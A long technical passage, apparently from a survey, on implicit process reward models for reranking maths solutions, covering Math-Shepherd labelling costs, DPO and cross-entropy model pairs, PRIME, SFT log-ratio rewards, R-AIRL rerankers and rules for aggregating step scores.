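The main alternative to whole-solution labels is to label every step automatically. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced an explicit process reward model trained on such labels. To label a step, a model completes the solution from that step several times, and each final answer is checked. The label is either the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer or a hard label, which is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise.

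These labels measure whether a solution can still succeed, not whether a step is valid. If a step contains an arithmetic slip and one of eight completions repairs it, the hard label is still 1. A valid step on a very hard problem may get a 0 because none of the eight completions reaches the answer.

With ten steps per solution and eight completions per step, labelling one solution takes 80 completions. A dataset of 264,000 solutions would take about 21 million. Yuan and colleagues reimplemented *Math-Shepherd* on their own training data and counted the floating-point operations (FLOPs) for collecting data and training. It required about 38.8 times as many FLOPs as the cross-entropy pair. The factor is below 80 presumably because completions from late steps are short and both methods also use FLOPs for training.

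Compared with the DPO pair, the factor ranged from 40.3 to 146.5 across three amounts of training data. The highest value probably comes from the smallest dataset, where few problems yield a preference pair, so DPO has little to train on. If so, that value is a poor measure of efficiency, because DPO was clearly undertrained with two samples per problem.

The saving on labels applies only to development. Scoring a candidate this way requires running two models, whereas scoring it with an explicit process reward model of the same size requires one. In Yuan and colleagues' GPU timings for best-of-N, sampling and scoring together took about 1.4 times as long with two scoring models as with one when the generator had 8 billion parameters, and 1.1 times as long when it had 70 billion. A team that uses a small generator and scores enough candidates could spend more on running the second model than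 it saved on labels.

### Which training data mattered

Yuan and colleagues trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the problems, and separately on two, four and eight samples per problem. More data of either kind generally helped, though results were less consistent when the pair reranked solutions from the largest generator, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Increasing the number of samples per problem made more difference than increasing the number of problems.

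For DPO, part of this difference comes from pairing. With p = 0.5 and each solution used in at most one pair, two samples per problem give an average of 0.5 pairs and eight give 2.9, nearly six times as many. Going from 25% to 100% of the problems only quadruples the number of pairs. Cross-entropy does not need pairs, and it improved all three generators even with one sample per problem. It therefore suits datasets with a single graded attempt per problem, such as logged answers from users.

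Five further changes to the DPO training data brought no consistent gain. The table gives best-of-N accuracy averaged over three generators and three values of N. These averages are recalculated from the nine individual accuracies, because the averages that Yuan and colleagues report do not match their own rows.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original maths data | 50.4% |
| Plus general instructions from UltraFeedback | 50.2% |
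| Plus coding problems from UltraInteract | 49.9% |
| Near-duplicate solutions removed | 48.2% |
| Half of the samples replaced with the untuned base model's | 49.9% |
| Second training stage on step labels | 50.1% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that off-topic problems hurt performance. Their figures only weakly support this, since a drop of half a point is two or three of the 500 test problems. It is safer to conclude that such problems waste compute. Removing near-duplicates lowered the score by two points, close to the result for a pair of models trained on a similarly reduced amount of data. Repeated solutions therefore still seem useful for training, and the base model's more varied solutions added nothing.

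The step-label experiment is the most relevant to the method because it tests what a pair loses by training without step labels. Yuan and colleagues trained the pair further with a version of KTO that raised the scores of steps labeled good and lowered the others, using labels from their reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since these labels were noisy and another training method might use them better. Best-of-N can also miss improvements, because a pair can get better at scoring individual steps without choosing different solutions.

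### A good verifier can be a poor solver

The tuned model can still write solutions of its own. Yuan and colleagues tested this on MATH-500, where the starting checkpoint solved 45.2% of the problems. The model solved 25.8% after DPO, 28.6% after cross-entropy and 35.6% after NCA. Only KTO improved the result, to 46.6%, although it produced the weakest verifier of the four. The gain from KTO is seven problems and could be chance, but the 19-point loss after DPO is far too large to be chance.

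A likely explanation is that the losses constrain only the tuned model's probabilities for the training solutions, and only relative to the reference model's. Suppose training halves the probability of a right solution and divides the probability of a wrong one by 100. With β = 0.05, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, and the two cross-entropy losses together fall from 1.39 to 1.30. The pair of models ranks the two solutions correctly, but the tuned model is now half as likely to write the right one. The lost probability goes to other texts, which may be wrong or incoherent. NCA's finite target for right solutions should limit this effect, which fits its smaller drop in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not account for the good result with KTO.

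In practice, this means keeping the generator and the tuned model separate. The share of held-out pairs in which a verifier scores the right solution higher than the wrong one is also a better criterion for deciding when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. The verifier's accuracy as a solver is a bad criterion for both decisions.

### Refreshing the pair on new samples

A verifier learns from the mistakes of the model that wrote its training solutions, and those mistakes change when the generator changes. In reinforcement learning, the generator changes constantly because it learns from its own graded samples. Cui and colleagues developed PRIME, a system that updates the tuned model along with the generator.

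PRIME starts the generator, the tuned model and the reference model from the same checkpoint. In each round, the generator writes four solutions to each of 256 problems and a checker grades them. The software drops problems that are too easy or too hard, which also keeps right and wrong solutions in balance. The tuned and reference models together score every token of the remaining solutions, and then a cross-entropy update trains the tuned model on the new grades. The generator learns from both the token scores and the grades, and the next round samples from the updated generator. Reinforcement learning uses the grades anyway, so updating the tuned model requires no extra labels. The update does make training slower, with an average round lasting 680 seconds, compared with 531 seconds for training on grades alone.

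To test whether the updates were necessary, Cui and colleagues trained another tuned model in advance on 500,000 additional samples from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, then measured how often it scored right solutions above wrong ones as the generator changed. Without updates its accuracy started high and declined steadily, but with updates it rose. The best generator was trained with a tuned model that had no advance training and learned only from the generator's current samples. Cui and colleagues suspect that matching the training samples to the generator mattered more than having a larger dataset.

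Two other choices, the size of the reward model and the choice of reference model, made little difference. A 7-billion-parameter generator reached average accuracies of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% with reward models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. Replacing the fixed reference model with the current generator gave similar training rewards, even though the prefix score then averages over continuations from the same model that generates the rest of the response.

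These experiments all measure how well a generator learns, and none tests the reranking of finished solutions. They still suggest that, for reranking, it is better to sample the training solutions from the generator whose output the model pair will score, and to retrain the pair when that generator is replaced. This match isn't required, since the pairs that Yuan and colleagues trained on samples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama also improved the selection of solutions from Mistral and from the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

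Later training recipes keep the refreshing but change the loss. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains on pairs of a software agent's attempts at the same task, using a DPO-type loss and the agent's previous version as the reference model. It describes PRIME as limited to tasks with binary outcomes. That seems too strict, because Cui and colleagues use the share of tests passed as the outcome for code, and the cross-entropy formula works with any label between 0 and 1. Pairs have an advantage when outcomes are scores on an open-ended scale, because they only require knowing which attempt did better.

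In 2026 Gao and colleagues proposed applying the outcome label to every prefix of a solution instead of only the whole. With Qwen3-0.6B, this raised best-of-N accuracy to 28.1%, compared with 26.3% for the cross-entropy loss and 25.1% for DPO. Yuan and colleagues found that DPO did better than cross-entropy, so both are worth testing on one's own generator and problems.

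## Getting the score from demonstrations alone

All the training losses for labelled data need solutions that a person or a program has marked as wrong. Fields such as clinical reasoning and financial analysis have few of these, but they do have expert demonstrations, which are enough to build a pair of models. The tuned model is a checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each token in the demonstrations given the tokens before it. The reference model is the same checkpoint before fine-tuning. The log-ratio score is then high for texts that fine-tuning made more probable. There is a good statistical reason to treat this score as a reward, but it rewards resemblance to the expert.

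### The best classifier between two sources

Suppose a classifier reads solutions to one problem, half of them demonstrations and half samples from the reference model. For each solution y it outputs D(y), its estimate of the probability that y is a demonstration. If p_E is the distribution of the expert's solutions, the classifier's average cross-entropy loss is

$$-\frac12\sum_y\Big[p_E(y)\log D(y)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\big(1-D(y)\big)\Big]$$

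Each solution has its own term in the sum, so one can minimise the terms separately. Setting the derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p_E(y)}{p_E(y)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)}=\log\frac{p_E(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The left side of the second equation is the classifier's log-odds. If the expert writes a certain short solution 3% of the time and the reference model writes it 1% of the time, the best classifier outputs 0.75, and the log-odds are log 3 = 1.10. Using ten reference samples for every demonstration would lower the log-odds of every text by log 10 without changing the ranking.

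Fine-tuning supplies the unknown half of this ratio. The SFT loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence of the expert's distribution from the tuned model's, so it is lowest when the two distributions match. If fine-tuning were perfect, the log-ratio score with β = 1 would therefore equal the log-odds of the best possible classifier, without training a classifier or sampling from the reference model. Real fine-tuning only approximates this. A dataset typically contains one demonstration per problem, so the tuned model has to infer from other problems what else the expert might have written.

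How well the classifier's log-odds identify correct solutions depends on how the expert's demonstrations differ from the reference model's samples. In the ideal case, the expert's solutions follow the same distribution as the reference model's correct ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1/p for every correct solution, where p is the reference model's success rate, and zero for every incorrect one, so the score ranks every correct solution above every incorrect one. Keeping only the reference model's correct samples would produce such data, but that requires an answer checker, which is not available here.

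In general, the log-ratio splits into two parts. Let c stand for whether solution y is right or wrong. Then

$$\log\frac{p_E(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\log\frac{p_E(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}+\log\frac{p_E(y\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)}$$

The first part depends only on correctness. If the expert is right 98% of the time and the reference model 40%, this part is 0.90 for right solutions and −3.40 for wrong ones, a gap of 4.30. The second part contains all the other differences between the expert's texts and the reference model's, such as wording, layout, length and choice of method. Over a solution of 200 tokens, an average difference of 0.03 per token adds up to 6, enough to rank a wrong solution above a right one. This can happen even if both models estimate their distributions perfectly.

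### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behavior. One approach is to assume that the expert is the ideal tuned model for some reward r. By the formula for that model, r(y) equals β times the log-ratio of the expert to the reference model, plus a constant for each problem. This attributes every difference between the expert and the reference model to reward, so an expert's habit of restating the question is treated as something the expert was trying to achieve.

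In practice r is unknown, so we look for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable under this formula. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) derives the update for a general reward model, which raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of answers sampled from the model that is optimal for the current reward. This normally requires fresh samples at every step. But if the reward is itself a log-ratio, the part of the update that involves samples averages to zero because the tuned model's probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves only the expert part, and this is the SFT update.

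Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive the same result differently. They look for the model whose token choices are statistically closest to the expert's, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They rewrite this as a search over rewards, each paired with the model that is optimal for it. When they measure closeness by total variation, one of several distances between distributions, the objective reduces to the tuned model's log-probability of the demonstrations plus terms that don't affect training. They conclude that SFT learns an implicit reward of the same form as DPO's.

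The step that uses total variation is valid only for rewards between −1/2 and 1/2, and a log-ratio over a long solution can easily fall outside that range. More importantly for a verifier, the reference model is one of the terms that don't affect training. The same fine-tuned model is optimal for one reward if the reference is its starting checkpoint, and for another reward if the reference is a different checkpoint. The derivation therefore allows the starting checkpoint as the denominator but gives no evidence that it is the best choice.

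Because the SFT loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point, Wang, Cheng and colleagues recommend a smaller learning rate. In one comparison on instruction following, this raised the model's win rate after later DPO training from 15.6% to 21.5%. The comparison evaluated generated answers, so it does not show whether a smaller learning rate also makes the ratio a better scorer.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the link between the two kinds of training adjustable. They rewrite inverse soft Q-learning (IQLearn), an existing method of inverse reinforcement learning, as SFT with an extra penalty. For a token a that follows the text s and produces the text s′, the loss is

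$$\lambda\Big(v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,v(s')\Big)^2-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

averaged over the demonstrations. Here v(s) is an estimate of the future reward from s, γ is a discount on later rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in the large brackets is, up to scale, the reward that the model implies for the token, so the penalty discourages extreme rewards. With λ = 0 the loss is plain SFT. Plain SFT is thus a limiting case of inverse reinforcement learning in which nothing restrains the implied rewards.

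### Style against correctness

The derivations all use data in which errors never appear. Suppose someone buys six tickets at $7 each with a $50 note, and the question asks for the change. The demonstrations explain each step in full sentences, while the reference model often writes bare equations. Two candidates are available:

- "50 − 6 × 7 = 8."
- "Six tickets cost 6 × 7 = 42 dollars. The change is therefore 50 − 42 = 18 dollars."

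The first is right and the second is wrong. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the second can win.

| Candidate | Log-ratio from wording | Log-ratio from numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare equation, right | −2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Full sentences, wrong | 3.5 | −1.8 | 1.7 |

The pair does penalise the wrong number here, but the familiar wording outweighs the penalty. In other cases there may be no penalty. When a demonstration continues "50 − 42 =" with "8", the SFT update raises the logit of "8" (the raw score the model computes for that token before converting scores into probabilities) and lowers the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. The same rule applies to "18", which is an error, and "eight", which is another way to write the answer. Any further distinction between them must come from what the model has already learned about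 arithmetic.

Demonstrations and reference samples often come from different writers, so style is the easiest way to tell them apart. Paired outcome labels reduce this problem, because right and wrong solutions from the same generator usually share a style. Generating the candidates with the tuned model would also help somewhat, since they would all have roughly the expert's style and differ less in wording. A fluent mistake could still score higher than a clumsy correct solution.

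### Reading a reward from one model

EndoRM (endogenous reward model) needs no reference model. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim that every language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model. They prove that its reward is equivalent to one learned by inverse reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proof assumes that the training data are near-optimal expert demonstrations. This is a strong assumption for a model trained on ordinary web text, which contains a lot of bad mathematics.

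The method treats each logit as a Q-value, the total reward to expect after choosing that token. The value of a partial text is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits at the next position. Subtracting the value after a token from the token's own logit gives its reward, an operation called the inverse soft Bellman operator. With a discount of 1 and ℓ for the logits, the reward of the t-th token is

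$$r_t=\ell(y_t\mid y_{<t})-V_t,\qquad V_t=\log\sum_a e^{\ell(a\mid y_{\le t})}$$

For example, suppose the token "42" has a logit of 3, and the next position has two possible tokens with logits of 2 and 1. The value at that next position is log(e² + e¹) = 2.31, so the reward for "42" is 3 − 2.31 = 0.69.

*LC-ERD* (2026) gives a similar derivation, and Wang, Cheng and colleagues also prove that logits act as Q-values during SFT, though only up to an unknown offset for each partial text. Adding 5 to all logits at a position leaves every probability there unchanged, but in the example it would change the reward of "42" from 0.69 to −4.31 and raise the reward of the following token by 5. As Wulfmeier and colleagues point out, the values derived from a pretrained model's logits can therefore be arbitrarily inaccurate, even when its probabilities are good. Wang, Cheng and colleagues assume that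 the offsets vary less between texts than the true values do. A two-model ratio avoids this problem because it uses only probabilities.

The offsets cancel when one adds up the rewards of a whole solution, but what remains is a familiar quantity. A token's logit equals its log-probability plus the value of the text before it, so all the intermediate values cancel as well. If the value after the last token counts as zero, then

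$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=\log\pi(y)+V_0$$

where V₀ depends only on the problem. The summed reward therefore ranks the solutions to one problem exactly as their log-probability does, including the preference for short solutions. A discount or an average over tokens would change the ranking. The two-model score differs from it by the reference model's log-probability of the same text.

Wulfmeier and colleagues measured how informative one-model rewards are. They summed the token rewards for solutions sampled from their trained models and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and task metrics, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On GSM8K, the correlation with accuracy for plain SFT was −0.02 with a calculator and 0.04 without one. IQLearn reached 0.17 in both cases after they mixed some of the model's own samples into its training. On a summarisation task, they used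 a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, and the correlation was −0.05 for SFT and 0.64 for IQLearn.

The near-zero correlations fit the poor record of log-probability as a selector, but they do not show whether a ratio would do better, because the experiment used no reference model. They also appear to pool solutions from the entire validation set, so differences between problems could hide some ability to rank solutions to the same problem. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that IQLearn's correlations were consistent across tasks only when training included the model's own samples, which suggests that demonstrations alone provided too little information about the texts the reward later had to score.

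### The ratio as a training reward

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio of two models' probabilities. It subtracts the log-probability under a reference model because log-probability alone would favor short answers. The reference is a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning, so the ratio measures what the model learned in the second half.

This choice may also reduce the problem of style. If a model learns the format of the demonstrations early and keeps improving at the content, the halfway checkpoint will already have learned the format, so much of the format's effect on the score cancels. Li, Vu and colleagues instead justify the choice by less length bias and a reward that varies less during training. Whether the halfway checkpoint gives a better verifier than the starting checkpoint remains to be tested.

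They illustrate the reward with a wage problem scored by a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. A worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for five hours of overtime, for a total of $460. In an altered copy of the solution, the overtime calculation reads 5 × 2.2 × 10 = 110, and the total becomes $510. The first digit of "2.2" received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens hardly changed. The reward located the error even though no training label had marked it. However, this is a single example, and the two solutions share nearly all their wording, so it does not test whether the reward can locate an error when the solutions also differ in style.

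In the main experiment, Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a collection of general instructions with model-written answers. They then trained each model further, using the ratio to reward its own samples. The further-trained models scored higher than the SFT models on instruction-following benchmarks. A reward that ranks maths solutions badly can still produce this kind of gain, because clearer and more complete answers also raise these scores.

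Their theoretical guarantee is also weak for long texts. If the learned reward increases by some amount, the true reward is guaranteed to increase by at least that amount minus 2H times the largest error in any token's reward, where H is the number of tokens. With 400 tokens and a largest error of only 0.01, the amount subtracted is 8.

None of the experiments above tests the method directly by sampling several solutions to each maths problem, ranking them by the ratio of a demonstration-tuned model to its starting checkpoint, and comparing the top-ranked solution with the majority vote. Li, Vu and colleagues use the ratio to train a generator, Wang, Cheng and colleagues measure the quality of generators after different kinds of fine-tuning, and Wulfmeier and colleagues evaluate rewards from a single model. Only the density-ratio argument therefore supports using this ratio for best-of-N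 selection, because these experiments don't measure how accurately it selects solutions.

### An explicit reward from expert demonstrations

The alternative is to train the classifier itself. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) does this with a method called R-AIRL and tests the result as a reranker. The classifier is a language model with its usual output layer replaced by one that gives, for each token, the log-odds that the token belongs to a good solution. This is the same kind of quantity as in the density-ratio argument, but one model computes it directly.

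They label the demonstrations as good, along with every generated solution that reaches the same final answer, because they expect that labelling all generated solutions as bad would teach the classifier to recognise style. The bad examples are generated solutions with a different answer and demonstrations with deliberate errors. For GSM8K, a program creates these errors by flipping arithmetic signs, changing numbers or swapping the final answer with an intermediate result. For the medical and general-science questions, a language model writes plausible arguments for wrong options.

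This method requires final answers that a program can compare, although Fanconi and colleagues describe it as learning without an external verifier. The comparisons amount to outcome labels if the demonstration's answer is right. Fanconi and colleagues also chose checkpoints by their accuracy on validation problems. The method would need changes for proofs or essays, which a program can't compare in this way.

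The generator and the classifier are trained adversarially, each improving against the other. After a 250-step warm-up for the classifier, each round samples eight solutions per problem, updates the classifier three times, and then updates the generator once to increase its reward. The classifier also trains on stored samples from earlier rounds so that it can still detect old mistakes. The reward has three versions, which differ in the tokens the classifier trains on: only the last token (sparse), every fifteenth token (interval), or every token (dense).

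This kind of training can fail as the generator approaches the expert. Cai and colleagues observed that when a critic judges one answer at a time, its judgments then approach random guesses. The density-ratio formula predicts this, because the log-odds are zero for every text when the two distributions are identical. Cai and colleagues replaced this critic with one that compares a generated answer with an expert answer and can label them a tie. Comparing final answers gives the classifier of Fanconi and colleagues something to learn even when the distributions are identical, because the generator's own solutions appear among both the good and the bad examples.

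Their most informative reranking test uses solutions from generators trained only by SFT. The table shows how many percentage points reranking eight samples from Qwen2.5-7B gains over choosing one of them at random. A random choice was correct on 70.1% of the GSM8K problems and 48.1% of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

| Scorer | GSM8K, highest score | GSM8K, voting | MMLU-Pro, highest score | MMLU-Pro, voting |
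|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority voting) | – | 13.0 | – | 5.7 |
| Log-probability | 1.3 | – | 2.1 | – |
| Sparse reward | 10.5 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Interval reward | 8.7 | 13.7 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Dense reward | 11.0 | 14.4 | 0.9 | 6.2 |

The voting columns show weighted voting for the three rewards. On GSM8K, the dense reward alone did worse than majority voting, and the combination beat both. On MMLU-Pro, the dense reward alone was barely better than chance, while the sparse reward beat majority voting by 1.2 points. So the best reward depends on the problems, and choosing it requires some labelled validation data.

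Across three generators, three rewards and both benchmarks, choosing the highest-scoring of eight samples beat majority voting in only 6 of 18 cases, while weighted voting beat it in 16, by at most 2.1 points. Fanconi and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of roughly two points on either side for accuracies of this kind. Comparing methods on the same samples is more precise, but several of the individual leads could still be chance. The consistency across cases is better evidence for weighted voting than any single lead.

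The reward helps most when there are few samples, as seen in the gains over a random choice for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with the dense reward.

| Samples | Majority voting | Highest reward | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| 8 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| 16 | 15.6 | 11.1 | 15.7 |

When two samples disagree, neither answer has a majority, so any informative score has an advantage over voting. With 16 samples, the reward added only 0.1 points to voting. But with eight samples from Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, majority voting added 2.7 points, the dense reward alone added 5.8, and the combination added 4.1. Combining a good score with voting can therefore reduce the gain when the generator's most common answers are unreliable.

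Fanconi and colleagues report their largest gain, 17.4 points, for a generator that adversarial training had badly damaged. After training with the dense reward, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 38.4% of GSM8K problems. Selecting from 16 samples raised this to 55.7%, still far below the 70.1% that the SFT model achieved with one sample. Sparse rewards made training more stable, and the generator trained with them solved 85.8% with one sample and 88.8% after reranking.

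The rewards also carried over to other problems and generators. Fanconi and colleagues trained interval rewards with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on each of three datasets, then used them to rerank 16 samples from the SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B. Reranking beat a random choice for all 18 combinations of reward and test set. The largest gain on GSM8K was 13.0 points, less than the 15.6 points from majority voting with the same generator and number of samples.

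Another experiment comes close to testing the density-ratio argument. Fanconi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K with a classifier that only separated demonstrations from generated solutions, then added answer comparison and the artificial errors. They measured how often the reward ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one; chance would give 50%.

| Examples used to train the classifier | Right ranked above wrong | Gain from reranking |
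|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations against generated solutions | 62% | 4 points |
| With comparison of final answers | 77% | 8 points |
| Also with changed numbers | 78% | 10 points |
| Also with swapped answers | 84% | 15 points |
| Also with flipped signs | 85% | 18 points |

The first classifier's reward correlated more strongly with a solution's format (0.28) than with its correctness (0.18). With answer comparison and all the artificial errors, the correlation with correctness rose to 0.54 and the correlation with format fell to 0.11. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each classifier trained its own generator, and the first generator solved only 31% of problems, compared with 56% to 58% for the others. A two-model ratio might also do better than the first classifier, since it starts from two full language models instead of a new output layer. Still, 62% is the closest available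 estimate of what the contrast between expert and model can contribute by itself.

The artificial errors might also improve the two-model method. A demonstration and its corrupted copy have the same style and differ only at the error, so they can form a preference pair for DPO without an answer checker or generated solutions. Fanconi and colleagues did not train on such pairs. The benefit would depend on whether flipped signs and altered numbers resemble the generator's own mistakes.

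## Turning token ratios into one score per solution

Model pairs trained on graded solutions and those built from demonstrations both give a log-ratio for every token of a candidate solution. Best-of-N needs a single score per solution, so it must combine these log-ratios. The method of combining them can change which solution is selected.

### Running both models over the same tokens

PRIME-RL's *EurusPRM-Stage2* is a released implicit process reward model whose reference is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Its documentation includes a short scoring program, which works as follows:

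1. Join the steps with blank lines, put the problem and solution into the chat template, and convert the text to tokens once.
2. Run both models over these tokens and record the log-probability that each model gives to every token.
3. Subtract the reference model's values from the tuned model's and multiply by β.
4. Set the results for the problem's tokens to zero.
5. Keep a running total and read it at the end of each step.

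Neither model generates any text, so each needs only one pass over the solution. The running totals are prefix scores, and the differences between them are step scores.

Computing a ratio for each token requires both models to use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer keeps "42" as a single token and the other splits it into "4" and "2", their log-probabilities can't be matched token by token. One could still compare sums over whole steps, but the results would partly reflect how each tokenizer splits the text. Using the tuned model's starting checkpoint as the reference avoids the problem, as long as training did not change the vocabulary.

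The chat template, the fixed wording and markers around the problem and the answer, must also be the same for both models. If only the tuned model's input uses a template, the ratio includes the template's effect. The format should also resemble the training data. When PRIME-RL put "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on in front of the steps in an error-finding test, the pair's F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) on GSM8K problems rose from 56.6 to 67.0.

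Not zeroing out the problem's tokens adds the same constant to every candidate's total, so the ranking by total stays the same. The ranking by mean can change because the constant is divided by different lengths. The ranking by lowest step can also change because the entire constant is added to the first step.

Step boundaries cause subtler errors. Many tokenizers merge a full stop and the following blank line into one token, so the separator has to count towards the step before it. PRIME-RL's program locates a boundary by formatting the solution up to that step and counting the tokens. If the template ends every answer with an end-of-turn marker, the count includes a marker that isn't at that point in the full solution, and the boundary can land a token or two inside the next step. This does little harm when those tokens are a predictable label such as "Step 2", and it never affects the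 total.

The score should include the marker that ends the full solution. A solution's probability includes the probability of stopping where it ends, and the tuned model may assign a low probability to stopping before an answer is given. The program includes the marker in the last step, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise counts it in a response's length if its log-probability enters the score. Candidates that hit the length limit have no end marker, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the others.

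### Three solutions and four rules

Suppose three candidates have these step scores: X = (0.9, 0.8, −0.6), Y = (0.2, 0.2), and Z has twelve steps of 0.1 each.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.10 | 0.40 | 1.20 | Z |
| Mean per step | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.10 | X |
| Lowest step | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Y |
| Weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.31 | X |

X has the prefix scores 0.9, 1.7 and 1.1. The last prefix score of any solution is its total, because the running sum then includes every step, so ranking solutions by either one is the same rule. Ranking them by their lowest prefix score is not the same as ranking them by their lowest step score. The lowest prefix scores of the three solutions are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, so X would win even though it contains the worst step. Anyone who uses PRIME-RL's program with the lowest-step rule therefore needs to convert its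 output to step scores first.

When the token scores are summed, high-scoring steps can make up for a low-scoring one. The cross-entropy and DPO losses adjust this total, and with a perfectly trained pair of models, it ranks every correct solution to a problem above every wrong one.

The lowest-step rule is based on the assumption that one error ruins a solution. Yuan and colleagues use it for their best-of-N results. It makes sense for mathematics, but a low step score does not always indicate an error. For example, suppose a perfectly trained pair with β = 1 scores two solutions to a problem that the reference model solves 5% of the time. The correct solution first raises the reference model's chance of success to 60%, then lowers it to 30% with an unusual substitution, and then reaches the answer. By the formula for the ideal pair, its step scores are 0.63, −0.29 and 0.58. The wrong solution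 makes a fatal mistake in its first step, which scores −0.08, and every later step scores zero because the chance of success stays at zero. The lowest-step rule ranks the wrong solution higher, while adding up the step scores ranks the correct one higher, at 0.92 against −0.08.

The mean measures quality as a rate, so routine steps that score zero lower the mean of a good solution and raise the mean of a bad one. For example, two steps with a total of −1 have a mean of −0.5, and adding eight steps that score zero raises it to −0.1. Dividing by tokens instead of steps can also change which solution wins. If X has 110 tokens, Y has 20 and Z has 240, the means per token are 0.010, 0.020 and 0.005, so Y wins instead of X.

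Using shrinking weights assumes that early steps matter most. If X's scores came in the opposite order (−0.6, 0.8, 0.9), its weighted sum would drop from 1.1 to 0.1 and X would fall from first place to last. One argument for such weights is that an early step often determines the method, but an arithmetic error in the last line makes the answer wrong as surely as one in the first.

All the rules except the total and the mean per token depend on how the software divides the solution into steps. If X had no blank line between its second and third steps, the software would count them as one step with a score of 0.2. X's lowest step score would then equal Y's.

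*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that the rule for combining step scores should depend on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, a product or minimum is reasonable. If each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the last one takes the whole solution into account. In the paper's experiments, the last score did best for models trained on such estimates, while the reverse held for models trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. A prefix score is closer to an estimate of eventual success, which favors using the total. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum and that the maximum did poorly, but it used the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof.

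### Length

Z has the highest total because it adds a small positive score twelve times. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) show the same pattern in real solutions in *LaSeR*. They sampled 32 solutions to one competition problem from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and scored them with that model as the tuned model and the Qwen2.5-7B base model as the reference. The prefix score rose with the number of tokens in all 32, and longer solutions tended to have higher final totals. Since wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones, they conclude that the total is unreliable for ranking.

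A single problem is weak evidence for this general conclusion, and the direction of the drift should depend on which model generated the candidates. The average log-ratio is never positive for the reference model's own samples and, by the same reasoning, never negative for the tuned model's. Totals therefore tend to fall with length for the reference model's samples and rise with length for the tuned model's, as in Yang and colleagues' test. If a third model generates the candidates, the totals could drift either way.

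Results on chat answers fit this account. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that a DPO pair's score correlates weakly with length on data like its training data, but substantially on responses from the tuned model. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the candidates were a model's own responses, and the preferred ones were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. With a length penalty, they were on average 21 characters shorter. People who label preferences often favor longer answers, so part of the original length bias probably came from the training data.

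A penalty of this kind can also remove useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. The paper notes that this assumes true quality is independent of length, which is doubtful in mathematics if wrong solutions tend to be longer. Selection accuracy would be a better guide to the strength of the correction than how completely it removes the correlation between score and length.

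The lowest-step rule has its own length bias, because each extra step is another chance for a low score. If step scores were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the lowest of two would average −0.56 and the lowest of twelve −1.63. A detailed solution would therefore tend to lose to a terse one even if their steps were equally sound.

Yang and colleagues train the model to indicate whether a solution is correct through the probability it assigns to one unused special token immediately after the solution. The score is β times the log-ratio for that token alone, so longer solutions don't add terms to it. The reference model's log-probability for the token is nearly constant, about −23 in their example, so they replace it with a fixed number and skip the reference model. With β = 0.1, the trained model's log-probability for the token should rise to about −13 after a correct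 solution. The method requires its own training loss, so it can't be used with an existing pair of trained and reference models.

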